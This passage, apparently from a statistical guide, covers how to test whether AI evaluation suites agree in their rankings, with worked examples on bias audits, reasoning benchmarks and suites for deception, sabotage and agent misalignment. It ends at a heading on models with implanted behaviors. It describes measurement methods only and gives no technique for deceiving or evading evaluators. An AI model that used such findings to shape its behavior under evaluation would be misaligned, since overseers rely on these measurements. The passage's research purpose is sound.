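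### Why resampling scenarios lowers the correlation

Observed scores already contain noise, and resampling the scenarios adds more. If T is again the variance of the models' true rates and E the variance from noise, resampling raises the variance of the scores from T + E to about T + 2E. If R₁ and R₂ are the two suites' reliabilities, the average correlation across resamples is roughly

observed correlation / √((2 − R₁)(2 − R₂))

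For two suites that measure exactly the same thing with a reliability of 0.5 each, resampling lowers the expected correlation from 0.5 to about 0.33. An interval based on those resamples would be centered well below the observed correlation, which already underestimates what the suites have in common.

In the eight-model example, the reliabilities are about 0.72 and 0.60, so the formula lowers the ordinary correlation from 0.71 to about 0.53. Tau-b falls from 0.57 to an average of about 0.48, assuming different models' flags occur on unrelated scenarios. Both would fall very little in suites with thousands of scenarios and well-separated models.

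The average of the resampled coefficients is therefore worth publishing next to the observed one. If the two are far apart, the scores are noisy and the interval is probably too low. The best solution is to run more scenarios, because more resamples would only estimate the same misplaced interval more precisely.

### RehearsalBench's interval of 0.50 to 0.92

In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) asked AI models to forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centers, such as adding evening staff or introducing an AI voice agent. They then had 12 models forecast the effects of 33 real organizational changes whose outcomes were already known, including software teams adopting AI coding tools and changes at government contact centers. Rho between the two model rankings was 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92.

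Siddiqui and Perera computed the interval by resampling the real changes 2,000 times, keeping changes from the same randomized study together and holding the models and their ranking on the simulated banks fixed. The interval therefore describes how well this benchmark ranking would match the same 12 models' ranking on other real changes of the same kind. They state that it leaves out uncertainty in the benchmark scores. They resampled the 14 simulated banks to get intervals for those scores, so they could have resampled both the banks and the real changes in each repetition.

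The upper limit equals the estimate, which looks odd. Siddiqui and Perera correctly explain that a rho of 0.92 is so close to the maximum that resampling can lower it much more than it can raise it. But hardly any resamples landed between 0.92 and 1, so the added noise is probably the larger part of the explanation. The models ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes had very similar scores, so a slightly different set of changes would easily reorder them. A test of whether the 12 models' real-change scores differed at all gave a p-value of 0.07.

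Two of the 33 changes, both from one US bank, also have a large influence on rho, which falls to 0.73 without them. About one resample in eight would omit both by chance, which helps explain why the lower limit is as low as 0.50.

An interval like this is hard to correct. One standard method reflects the interval around the estimate to undo the downward shift. Here that would give 0.92 to 1.34, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

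For new models, the analytic interval would be about 0.67 to 0.98. Its lower limit is higher than the bootstrap's, even though a claim about new models is more ambitious. The analytic formula doesn't add a second round of noise, and it ignores luck that all the models share, such as whether the two bank changes are included. It also assumes 12 unrelated models, but these come from only six developers, with three each from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both intervals support a positive relationship between the two rankings, but neither is good evidence that the true rho is as high as 0.9.

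### Fourteen models and reasoning efficiency

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) resampled the models instead. They ran 14 open-weight models on four reasoning benchmarks and measured efficiency as correct answers per 1,000 output tokens. They asked whether efficiency rankings carried over between benchmarks better than accuracy rankings did.

| Benchmarks compared | Rho for efficiency | Rho for accuracy |
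|---|---|---|
| CogniLoad and GSM8K | 0.88 (0.72 to 0.98) | 0.59 (0.04 to 0.93) |
| CogniLoad and ProofWriter | 0.71 (0.41 to 0.91) | 0.33 (−0.27 to 0.70) |
| CogniLoad and ZebraLogic | 0.50 (−0.10 to 0.94) | 0.35 (−0.25 to 0.88) |
| GSM8K and ProofWriter | 0.78 (0.46 to 0.96) | 0.30 (−0.36 to 0.71) |
| GSM8K and ZebraLogic | 0.42 (−0.09 to 0.83) | 0.78 (0.57 to 0.92) |
| ProofWriter and ZebraLogic | 0.58 (0.14 to 0.88) | 0.29 (−0.30 to 0.76) |

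The efficiency correlation is higher in five of the six rows, but most intervals are very wide. For CogniLoad and ZebraLogic, the data are consistent with both no relation and near-perfect agreement. The abstract's claim that efficiency rankings "remain stable across all benchmark pairs" is too strong for the two rows whose efficiency intervals include zero. Kaiser and colleagues are more careful in their limitations discussion, where they say that 14 models leave wide uncertainty about individual benchmark pairs.

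Overlapping intervals don't show that efficiency and accuracy carry over equally well, because both columns use the same 14 models. A better test would resample the models, calculate both coefficients each time and record the difference. If the interval for that difference excluded zero, it would support the claim of a difference for that pair of benchmarks. The six rows share models and benchmarks, so they aren't independent confirmations.

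Even these intervals may be too narrow. For the accuracy correlation of 0.78, the bootstrap gives an interval of 0.57 to 0.92, while the analytic formula gives 0.35 to 0.94. At least ten of the 14 models come from three developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Microsoft), and resampling them separately treats them as unrelated.

More test questions would do little to narrow the intervals for new models. The benchmarks already had between 298 and several thousand questions each, so the main limit on precision was the number of models. Resampling the questions would probably have given much narrower intervals, but those intervals would have applied only to these 14 models.

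Intervals from resampling models can be narrow when agreement is very strong. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compares shortened versions of three search benchmarks with the full versions, using 18 to 24 models. Its intervals for rho are 0.92 to 0.995, 0.91 to 0.998 and 0.88 to 0.997. A short version and its parent should agree closely because they test the same tasks, which is rarely true of two suites written by different teams.

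### Which interval to report

A company that only wants to know whether the suites agree on the eight models it could buy should resample scenarios in whole clusters, separately for each suite. If some models have few or no flags, the beta simulation is safer. The resulting interval does not generalize to a ninth model, so its caption should state that the models were fixed.

With a panel of five to fifteen models, the analytic interval is the better choice for a claim about new models. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used both approaches. It calculated Bonett and Wright's interval for the correlation between two rankings of ten models. For agreement between judges, it resampled 159 test items, keeping all the judgments of each item together. In the eight-model example, resampling the models might well give a narrower interval than the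 analytic one of 0.01 to 0.96, but that would reflect a weakness of resampling with so few models rather than extra precision.

Once a panel has 15 or 20 reasonably independent models, resampling them becomes a useful check on the formula, especially when there are many ties. Resampling is also convenient for statistics that have no simple formula, such as the difference between two correlations that share a suite.

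In principle, a claim about new models on new scenarios calls for resampling both. With a small panel, the analytic interval is more practical, because the spread between models already includes most of the scenario noise. Resampling both is likely to make the interval too wide when the suites are short. That is still safer than using an interval from resampling scenarios alone, which contained the new result as little as 58% of the time in the summarization test.

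One study may need more than one kind of interval. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use software tools, resampled its 14 held-out tasks to get intervals for the models' scores, and resampled 24 or 12 models to get intervals for correlations between measures. These are 90% intervals, and 95% intervals from the same data would typically be about a fifth wider. Any comparison with another study's intervals would need to account for differences in both the confidence level and what was resampled.

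## A published case with ten bias audits and ten frontier models

New York City requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias every year, and buyers of AI systems increasingly ask which model scores best on such audits. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different audits rank the same models alike. It concludes that audits can detect bias but can't support a ranking, probably because different audits measure different things. The paper reports each audit's reliability and enough other detail to check that explanation.

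### Ten audits on the same models

The ten audits each have 12 to 40 items about gender bias in occupations, for a total of 268. Guey and colleagues rebuilt the audits from their designs and ran them on ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model received every item three times at temperature 0, for a total of 8,040 calls. The repeats checked that answers were stable but added no new situations, so a model's score on the shortest audit is still based on 12 items.

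The questions in two of the audits, BBQ and BiasAsker, are so direct about stereotypes that the models nearly always gave neutral answers. Guey and colleagues left both out of the main ranking. The table shows the other eight. A positive lean favors men or fits a stereotype, and a negative lean favors women.

| Audit | What the model does | Average lean | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes invented people | 0.57 | 0.39 |
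| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a workplace opinion survey | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions with names swapped | 0.00 | −1.89 |
| BOLD | Continues open-ended text | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Reference Letters | Writes letters of recommendation | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| Hiring | Picks one of two equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 | 0.11 |

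Guey and colleagues report detecting bias in all eight audits, with intervals above zero. But they averaged the absolute size of each model's lean, and absolute values can't cancel out, so noise alone would give a positive average. The direction of the lean is better evidence. On five audits (Marked Personas, WinoBias, OpinionQA, Hiring and BiasLab), the average lean kept its sign in at least 95% of resamples of the items. On Discrim-Eval and Reference Letters, it did so only about half the time, which is what unbiased models would produce.

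### What pooling eight audits gains

The ranking test covers nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused every Hiring item. It ranks them by the size of their lean, regardless of direction. Kendall's W was 0.07. For eight unrelated rankings, W would average about 0.12 and exceed 0.23 only 5% of the time, so the result is far from significant (p = 0.83).

The W threshold of 0.23 corresponds to a mean rho of 0.12, and the observed W corresponds to a mean rho of −0.06. A single pair of audits ranking nine models would need a rho of 0.60 to pass the same one-sided test. Pooling eight audits lowers the required rho so much because it averages over 28 pairs. For unrelated rankings of nine models, rho has a standard deviation of 0.35 for one pair and 0.07 for the average of 28.

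The pooled test is therefore fairly powerful even with nine models. If every pair of audits had a true rho of 0.3, it would detect the agreement about 87% of the time, compared with about 18% for a test of one pair. Its power falls to about 69% for a true rho of 0.2 and 37% for 0.1. Guey and colleagues say that the test can rule out strong but not weak agreement, which seems right for agreement across all eight audits.

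Some of the audits could still agree with each other. Legendre simulated ten judges that included three small groups. Judges within a group tended to agree, but correlations between the groups were −0.3. The overall test of W failed to detect agreement, even with 50 objects to rank.

No single audit seems to explain the low W. W was 0.08 without BiasLab, which Guey and colleagues developed, and 0.05 without Reference Letters. Adding BBQ and BiasAsker raised it to 0.11, still well below the threshold of 0.19 for ten audits.

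### How much agreement the reliabilities allow

Only WinoBias and Hiring have even moderate reliability, at 0.57 and 0.56. A negative value means that the two halves of an audit ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. The correction for test length exaggerates such values, turning a split-half correlation of −0.49 for Discrim-Eval into −1.89. Guey and colleagues sensibly treat all negative values as showing no usable signal. The positive values are also very uncertain, with 95% intervals of −0.20 to 0.97 for Marked Personas and −0.54 to 0.97 for Hiring.

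Suppose that all eight audits measured exactly the same thing with these reliabilities, counting negative values as zero. Attenuation would reduce the expected rho to 0.57 for the best pair, Hiring and WinoBias, and to zero for every pair that includes any of the three audits with no signal. The average over all 28 pairs would be about 0.10, which corresponds to a W of 0.21.

That is below the threshold of 0.23, so the test would probably have missed the agreement. A non-significant W therefore can't show that the audits measure different things. Guey and colleagues write that agreement between "rulers this noisy is not to be expected", and they added a control to find out why the audits disagreed.

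### The control with six weaker models

The control adds six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B, to the ten frontier models. If the frontier models were too similar to rank, adding these models should make each audit more reliable. If the audits also measured the same thing, their rankings should start to agree.

Reliability rose for some audits, from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA, but agreement between audits did not improve. The six audits that covered all 16 models had a W of 0.13, which was not significant, compared with 0.16 on the frontier models alone and 0.11 on the weaker models alone. Guey and colleagues infer that reliability is low because the models are similar, and that the audits disagree because they measure different things. They call this the better-supported interpretation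 rather than proof.

The problem with this inference is that the improved reliabilities are still low. Even if the audits measured exactly the same thing, attenuation would limit the expected correlations to:

- √(0.71 × 0.22) = 0.40 for Marked Personas and BiasLab
- √(0.71 × 0.13) = 0.30 for Marked Personas and OpinionQA
- √(0.22 × 0.13) = 0.17 for BiasLab and OpinionQA

These are three of the 15 pairs. If the other three audits had no usable signal, the average rho over all 15 would be about 0.06, well below the about 0.12 needed for significance with 16 models. The control would then detect a single shared construct only about one time in five. The lack of agreement in the control is weak evidence that the audits measure different things.

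It also omits the two best audits, Hiring and WinoBias, which Guey and colleagues did not run on the weaker models. Those two could have tested the explanation much better because they already had moderate reliability on the frontier models.

Guey and colleagues also compared the two groups of models as a whole, and only two of the six audits rated the weaker group as more biased. Group averages are less noisy than single models' scores, so this is somewhat better evidence of disagreement. But some of the six audits have little signal, and a less capable model is not necessarily more biased.

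### The reply from the direction of bias

Guey and colleagues argue that if the audits all measured one thing with a lot of independent noise, the average leans would not show the pattern they do. The average lean is toward women in Hiring and BiasLab, which force the model to commit to an answer. It is toward the stereotype in Marked Personas and WinoBias, which show what the model writes or assumes by default. OpinionQA also leans toward the stereotype, although it asks for answers on a scale. The same split appears in their tests of socioeconomic bias, where models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions but wrote mildly stereotyped personas.

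This is good evidence that an audit's method of questioning affects the direction of the bias it finds, but it doesn't show that the audits rank models by different traits. Two bathroom scales can differ by five kilograms for everyone and still put people in the same order. Similarly, Hiring could shift every model toward women by the same amount without changing the ranking.

Ranking models by the size of their lean, regardless of direction, makes this harder to see. Because most models lean toward women on Hiring, a model that leans more toward men than the others usually ranks as less biased there. The same tendency makes it rank as more biased on WinoBias, where the models lean toward men. Mistral Large, for example, ranks as the most biased model on WinoBias, with a lean of 0.83, and the least biased on Hiring, with a lean of 0.00.

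Recomputed from the published averages, rho between Hiring and WinoBias is −0.61 when the models are ranked by the size of their lean and 0.54 when they are ranked from most female-favoring to most male-favoring. Because the sign depends on the scoring, the two most reliable audits aren't good evidence of disagreement. The 0.54 doesn't establish agreement either, since with nine models its interval is about −0.25 to 0.90.

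Guey and colleagues ranked the models by direction on all eight audits and got a W of 0.21 (p = 0.09). They dismiss this result partly because audits with a shared tilt can appear to agree. But a tilt that affects every model equally doesn't change any ranks, so the higher W means that the same models tended to lean further in the same direction. That is relevant to whether the audits measure a common trait, although they are right that it isn't agreement about which model is most biased.

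If one underlying lean drove all eight audits, then given their reliabilities, W should be about 0.21 by direction and 0.10 by size. The observed values are 0.21 and 0.07. Eight unrelated audits would average about 0.12 on both, which is close enough to the observed values that chance could explain them. The data therefore don't distinguish well between one trait measured badly and several different traits.

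For the six audits in the control, ranking the ten frontier models by direction gives a W of about 0.36, with a p-value near 0.01. This figure is hard to trust because it comes from a choice made after seeing the data and is higher than such unreliable audits should produce. Still, it shows that the lack of agreement depends on how the analyst scores direction.

### How much depends on forcing a choice

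Other studies suggest that part of the split between formats comes from forbidding ties. In *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), nine open-weight models compared résumés that differed only in a section of additional information. When the models had to choose, they heavily favored whichever candidate came first, and minority candidates appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent bias disappeared.

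*FairFund-Bench* (2026), an audit of decisions about charitable aid, found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them in side-by-side rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five current models and allowing ties. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the same rankings was 0.049. They caution that forcing a strict order may have caused part of the original reversal.

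Order effects alone could hardly explain why 273 of 278 decisions favored working-class candidates, unless those candidates nearly always appeared in the same position. The models clearly have a consistent preference when they have to choose. But a forced choice can reveal a tiny preference as well as a strong one, so it may be weak evidence of what a model would do if it could call the candidates equal.

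### How refusals removed models

Claude Sonnet 4 declined all the Hiring items on gender, explaining that it could not decide from names alone. Guey and colleagues excluded it from the entire ranking test, although it had scores on the other seven audits. Hiring is in only seven of the 28 pairs of audits, so averaging the pairwise correlations would have let them use Claude's scores in the other 21.

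More models dropped out when the study was repeated for age bias, leaving seven. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers on Hiring, and Gemini 3 Flash gave none on OpinionQA. Claude explicitly refused 83% of the time and otherwise avoided choosing. All ten models remained for socioeconomic status, where Claude refused only 8% of the Hiring items.

These models are not missing from the ranking at random. Refusing to choose between equal candidates by age is arguably the right response, so the ranking may exclude models because they behaved well. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals as a separate outcome. Counting refusals as "least biased" would reward a model for not answering, and counting them as neutral would treat a policy of refusing as a measurement of bias.

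### The fragile result for age

Age is the only one of the three subjects where the audits' agreement was significant.

| Test | Audits | Models | W | Mean rho | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 8 | 9 | 0.07 | −0.06 | 0.83 |
| Socioeconomic status | 6 | 10 | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.82 |
| Age | 8 | 7 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Age, without BiasAsker and OpinionQA | 6 | 8 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

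Guey and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the age result. It covers only seven models, and the interval from resampling them is 0.07 to 0.50. The hiring audit disagreed with the others, with a tau as low as −0.53 for one pair. The result also lost significance under two rules for excluding uninformative audits. Dropping BBQ and BiasAsker, which they had excluded from the gender analysis, raised the p-value to 0.054. Dropping BiasAsker and OpinionQA, which varied least between models on age, raised it to 0.14. The second rule also brought Gemini 3 Flash back into the comparison, because OpinionQA was the only audit it had no score on.

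They describe this as the result dissolving under the study's own rules, which overstates the case. BBQ had the second-largest spread between models of any audit on age, so there was little reason to drop it. A p-value of 0.054 is also not much weaker evidence than 0.012, especially with two fewer audits. For socioeconomic status, they kept BiasAsker because its standard deviation of 0.03 was just above their cutoff of 0.02. Both of the audits that were dropped under the second rule also pass that cutoff on age, so applying it consistently would leave the p-value at 0.012.

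On gender, BiasAsker's standard deviation was about 0.07, almost entirely because of Gemini 3 Flash. BiasAsker would also have passed the cutoff there, but the main test did not include it. Each exclusion is defensible on its own, but together they show how much freedom an analyst has. With seven models and three subjects tested, the age result at most justifies rerunning the test with the exclusion rule written down first.

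A side result is similarly fragile. Guey and colleagues averaged each model's leans across the audits and found that the US and Chinese models were equivalent within a margin of 0.10 (p = 0.044), but with a margin of 0.08 the p-value was 0.084. The average is also hard to interpret, because leans toward men on some audits can cancel leans toward women on others.

### How many items the audits would need

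Guey and colleagues used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how long three of the audits would have to be to reach a reliability of 0.8 on models this similar.

| Audit | Current items | Estimated reliability | Items for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 12 | 0.56 | 38 |
| Marked Personas | 40 | 0.39 | 248 |
| BiasLab | 32 | 0.11 | about 1,000 |

The paper calls these projections illustrative because the reliabilities are so uncertain. Hiring would need six items if its true reliability were 0.9, but about 190 if it were 0.2. New items would also have to be as informative as the old ones, which is hard to guarantee when expanding from 32 items to 1,000.

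Longer audits would make the study much more conclusive without any new models. If all eight audits had a reliability of 0.8 and measured the same thing, W would be about 0.83. A W of 0.07 would then be strong evidence that the audits rank models by different things.

Even so, the result would apply only to these versions of the audits. Guey and colleagues did not run the original code, and they call this their most important limitation. They also replaced the original classifiers for BOLD and Reference Letters with simple word lists, and they wrote Hiring for this study.

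### What carries over to suites for misalignment

The study concerns demographic bias, so it provides no direct evidence about whether suites for deception or sabotage agree. Ranking models by the size of their bias ignores its direction, but this problem should be rarer in those suites because a deception rate can only be higher or lower.

An analyst can apply the reliability check to any set of suites by averaging √(R₁R₂) over all the pairs, where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two suites in a pair, and converting the average to a W. If this W is close to what unrelated suites would produce, a low observed W is not evidence that the suites measure different things.

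Other studies have also found little agreement. *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Asgari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on seven bias metrics and found that even metrics of the same type often gave unrelated results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found less agreement in rankings among benchmarks for the same safety concept than among benchmarks for the same capability. It does not treat this as a sign that the safety benchmarks are poorly constructed, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions. Differences in reliability could also contribute.

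The closest comparison is *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which ranked 12 models on four benchmarks. ODCV-Bench measures misalignment in agents pursuing a goal, and the other three cover misuse and prompt injection. It found no evidence that the four rankings agreed. The most striking pair had a tau-b of −0.53, which suggests that models more vulnerable to prompt injection were less misaligned. Its p-value of 0.016 would be significant for a single planned test but not after correcting for all six pairs.

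*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a similar apparent trade-off, which disappeared when it tested more models. It ranked models on how often they helped with harmful tasks and on how well they recognized harmless behavior by other agents. The correlation between the two safety rankings was −0.64 with seven models, which could suggest that improving one kind of safety makes the other worse, but it was 0.02 with 18 models. The interval for the seven-model estimate was about −0.95 to 0.31, so seven models were too few to establish a trade-off.

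## Learning more from the same few models, and reporting the result

Adding 11 models made that apparent trade-off disappear, but researchers studying frontier models may already have included every one they can get. They can still run more scenarios, analyze their existing results more closely, add weaker or deliberately altered models, or combine their panel with an older one. These options differ in cost, and the last two also change what the result means.

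### More scenarios for the same models

The eight-model example took 1,600 transcripts, 100 from each model on each suite. Suppose that without noise the two suites would have a correlation of 0.8 across a large population of similar models. With the reliabilities estimated earlier (0.72 and 0.60), these are the approximate chances of detecting the agreement:

| Design | Extra transcripts | Power |
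|---|---|---|
| 8 models, 100 scenarios per suite | none | 23% |
| 8 models, 400 scenarios per suite | 4,800 | 42% |
| 8 models, unlimited scenarios | unlimited | 57% |
| 16 models, 100 scenarios per suite | 1,600 | 51% |

Adding scenarios raises power a lot at first, but with eight models it can't exceed 57%. Doubling the number of models would raise power more than quadrupling the scenarios, and would require a third as many extra transcripts.

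With unlimited scenarios, the order of the eight models would be exact on each suite. If both orders matched the current ones, the suites would disagree on exactly six of the 28 pairs, but the interval for tau among other models would still run from 0.002 to 0.86.

Even a smaller increase can be expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a guide to evaluation statistics from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. At $100 each, 4,800 extra transcripts would cost $480,000 and still not separate the closest pairs of models. If the observed rates on suite 1 are right, separating F from G would take about 1,500 scenarios per model, and separating D from E would take about 8,200. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests adding samples only until the intervals are as narrow as the decision requires.

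New scenarios usually add more information than repeated runs of old ones, but how much more depends on the task. In *New Report* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, fitted statistical models to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on two kinds of task. On word problems about tables, performance varied more from question to question, so new questions would add the most information. On questions about logical validity, the models answered the same question less consistently across runs, so repeated runs would remove more of the noise.

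### A probability for each pair

A single coefficient counts a pair of models separated by one flag the same as a pair separated by 13. Without collecting new data, an analyst can instead report how likely each pair's observed order is to be the true one.

For rare behaviors, coin tosses give a good approximation of the probability that one model's true rate is lower than another's. Assume every rate was equally plausible before the test. If the first model has x flags and the second has y, the probability that the first model's true rate is lower is the chance of more than x heads in x + y + 1 tosses. On suite 1, F has 8 flags and G has 11, so the probability that F is truly better is the chance of at least nine heads in 20 tosses, or 75%. If the two suites' errors are unrelated, multiplying such probabilities gives the chance that both suites truly order a pair the same way.

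| Pair | First model better, suite 1 | First model better, suite 2 | Same true order on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and H | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% |
| C and F | 93% | 99% | 92% |
| D and E | 61% | 25% | 44% |
| F and G | 75% | 9% | 30% |

Seven of the 28 pairs have at least a 90% chance of being in the same order on both suites. In each of the seven, A, B or C is better than F, G or H. F and G are the pair most likely to be in opposite orders, but the probability is only 70%. The data therefore support some specific agreements between the suites but no specific disagreement, which readers couldn't tell from a tau of 0.57.

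Thompson and three co-authors turned this idea into a coefficient for comparing automatic scores of machine translations with human ratings. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, define soft pairwise accuracy as the average, over all pairs of systems, of

1 − |p₁ − p₂|

where p₁ and p₂ are the one-sided p-values for the same pair under the two sets of scores. If the p-values were rounded to 0 or 1, this would be the ordinary share of pairs ordered alike. With 12 to 15 translation systems, the soft version ranked the automatic metrics more consistently when some systems were left out. It also found 31% more significant differences between metrics.

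Soft pairwise accuracy is risky to use for rare misbehavior because it gives full credit when both sets of scores are equally uncertain. Two suites that flagged nothing would have p-values of 0.5 for every pair of models and a perfect score of 1. The metric measures whether two suites would lead a reader to the same conclusions, including "can't tell", rather than whether they measure the same thing.

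Analysts also need a rule for calling two models different. *Don't Pass@k* does so only when their intervals don't overlap. This is stricter than a test at the 5% level, because two equally wide 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends an interval for the difference itself.

### Estimating the correlation from every transcript

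Averaged over all 28 pairs, the chance that both suites have the same true order is 71%, although the observed orders matched in 79% of pairs. The chance is lower partly because the coin-tossing calculation starts by assuming that a model's rate on one suite provides no information about its rate on the other. A hierarchical model drops this assumption and estimates the relation between the suites together with the rates.

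A simple version has two levels. The first sets the log-odds that a transcript contains the behavior equal to the sum of the suite's average, the model's tendency on that suite and an effect for the scenario. The second draws each model's two tendencies from a joint normal distribution, with a standard deviation for each suite and a correlation c between the two tendencies. Software then finds which values of c fit all the transcripts. Because c describes the underlying tendencies, noise doesn't pull it toward zero the way it does an ordinary correlation.

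The model also pools information. B has no flags on suite 2, but its estimated rate there will be above zero because the other models have flags. If the suites seem to be related, B's low rate on suite 1 will lower that estimate a little.

Psychologists developed these methods for the same problem. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, found that noise in 24 tasks was about eight times as large as the differences between people, and that dividing out such noise gave unstable results. Matzke, Ly and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference for Correlations in the Presence of Measurement Error*, describe a hierarchical model for a single correlation. A study using this model should report its estimate of c itself. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition*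 warns against estimating each person's tendency first and then correlating the estimates, because that treats the estimates as exact. However, its simulated example has 200 people, far more than the number of frontier models anyone can compare.

There is some evidence that the approach helps in AI evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found that a hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. Luettgau and colleagues say that their version works with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but that figure refers to the number of results, so it doesn't mean that eight models are enough to estimate a correlation.

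Their guide also says that hierarchical models can support a finding of equivalence when two intervals fully overlap. That rule is unsafe with small samples, because they produce wide intervals, which overlap more easily.

### How much the prior matters with ten models

A Bayesian hierarchical model needs a prior, which states which values of c were plausible before the data arrived. In the earlier example, ten AI models gave an observed correlation of 0.4, both reliabilities were 0.5, and dividing out the noise gave 0.8. The table shows the average of the plausible values of c for this example under three priors, assuming the reliabilities are known exactly.

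| Prior for c | Estimate, 10 models | 95% interval, 10 models | Estimate, 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values from −1 to 1 equally likely | 0.36 | −0.66 to 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Weak correlations more likely (proportional to 1 − c²) | 0.24 | −0.57 to 0.86 | 0.68 |
| All values from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.55 | 0.04 to 0.98 | 0.75 |

The choice of prior changes the estimate by 0.31 with ten models, compared with 0.07 with 100. The third prior also makes the interval exclude zero, but only because it rules out negative values. That prior's average was already 0.50, so the data from the ten models moved the estimate by just 0.05.

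Mehrvarz and Rouder (2023) propose assuming positive correlations to make estimates more precise when reliability is low. The assumption is reasonable for mental abilities, which decades of research have found to be positively related. In a comparison of two misbehavior suites, researchers would be assuming much of what they are trying to find out.

The standard deviations need priors too, and these can also affect c. *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology* (Yang and Rouder, 2026) tested three common priors in simulations. The inverse Wishart inflated correlations when set for too little variance and deflated them when set for too much. Few analysts would know in advance how much models differ in a rare behavior.

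A hierarchical analysis needs no new transcripts, only the result of each scenario and someone who can check the fit. It is well worth running to estimate each model's rate. For the correlation, an analyst with ten models should report the estimate under at least two priors. If the estimates differ as much as those in the table, the panel is too small to determine the correlation.

### Choosing more informative scenarios

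Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can show which scenarios are worth running. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, gave eight safety benchmarks to 192 models. They modeled the probability of a safe response as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's tendency to respond safely, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates models. The information from one response is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when a model responds safely half the time. If two scenarios separate models equally sharply, one that catches a model 1% of the time provides about a 25th as much information as one that catches it 50% of the time.

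More tempting scenarios are therefore an easy way to get a clearer ranking, but it may differ from the original one. DecepEval's reversals show that models that behave well without pressure can be among the worst under it, so researchers who make their scenarios more tempting should report that they did.

Short tests can work well when a large study has already identified the best items. For refusal strictness, 25 selected items ranked held-out models in nearly the same order as the full suite (rho = 0.94), while 25 random items reached 0.90. For truthfulness, the figures were 0.83 and 0.67. The advantage of selected items shrank as tests got longer. With 50 items, random selection recovered the scores of five of the eight benchmarks at least as well as an adaptive test that chose each item to suit the model. These models ranged from 1 billion parameters to about a trillion, so the same short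 tests would probably rank eight similar frontier models less accurately.

A panel of ten models couldn't identify the best items on its own. Even with as many models as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had, the fits were unstable without priors. They split their models into two halves and used the first to pick the 25 sharpest AdvBench items. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent sharpness, or 68% with priors. The researchers also caution that future models will need their own calibration.

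The study's three factors also help explain why two safety suites might rank models differently. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Besides refusal strictness, the factors were truthfulness, which was nearly unrelated to it (0.01), and contextual harm, which was moderately related (0.65). A suite that rewards refusals and one that rewards truthful answers should therefore produce different rankings. The researchers acknowledge that they can't clearly decide between two factors and three.

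### Adding older and smaller models

Adding older and smaller models, which are often cheap to run, can double the size of a panel, but the result then describes agreement across models of widely varying quality. This agreement is usually higher than agreement among frontier models alone, because the frontier models' narrower range of quality lowers the coefficient (restriction of range). A study that adds older and smaller models should publish the coefficient for the whole panel and for the frontier models alone.

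*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports results for a much larger panel of 53 models from 31 families. Testing them on 56 benchmarks took about 1,050 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. The researchers released the results, so the designer of a new suite can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings, which takes much less computing. They calculated their own intervals by resampling whole model families.

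The researchers dropped eight benchmarks before comparing rankings. On four of them, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, an earlier collection of benchmark results. Three models are too few to show much, but the models' outputs also supported the decision. On one benchmark, Llama-2-70B never gave an answer the scoring program could read.

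In a study of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks were much more likely to agree if both or neither used an AI judge. Once the researchers accounted for this, measuring the same concept did not predict closer agreement. Two deception suites might therefore agree partly because they share a scoring method, and adding more models would only make that agreement look more certain.

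### Models with implanted behaviors

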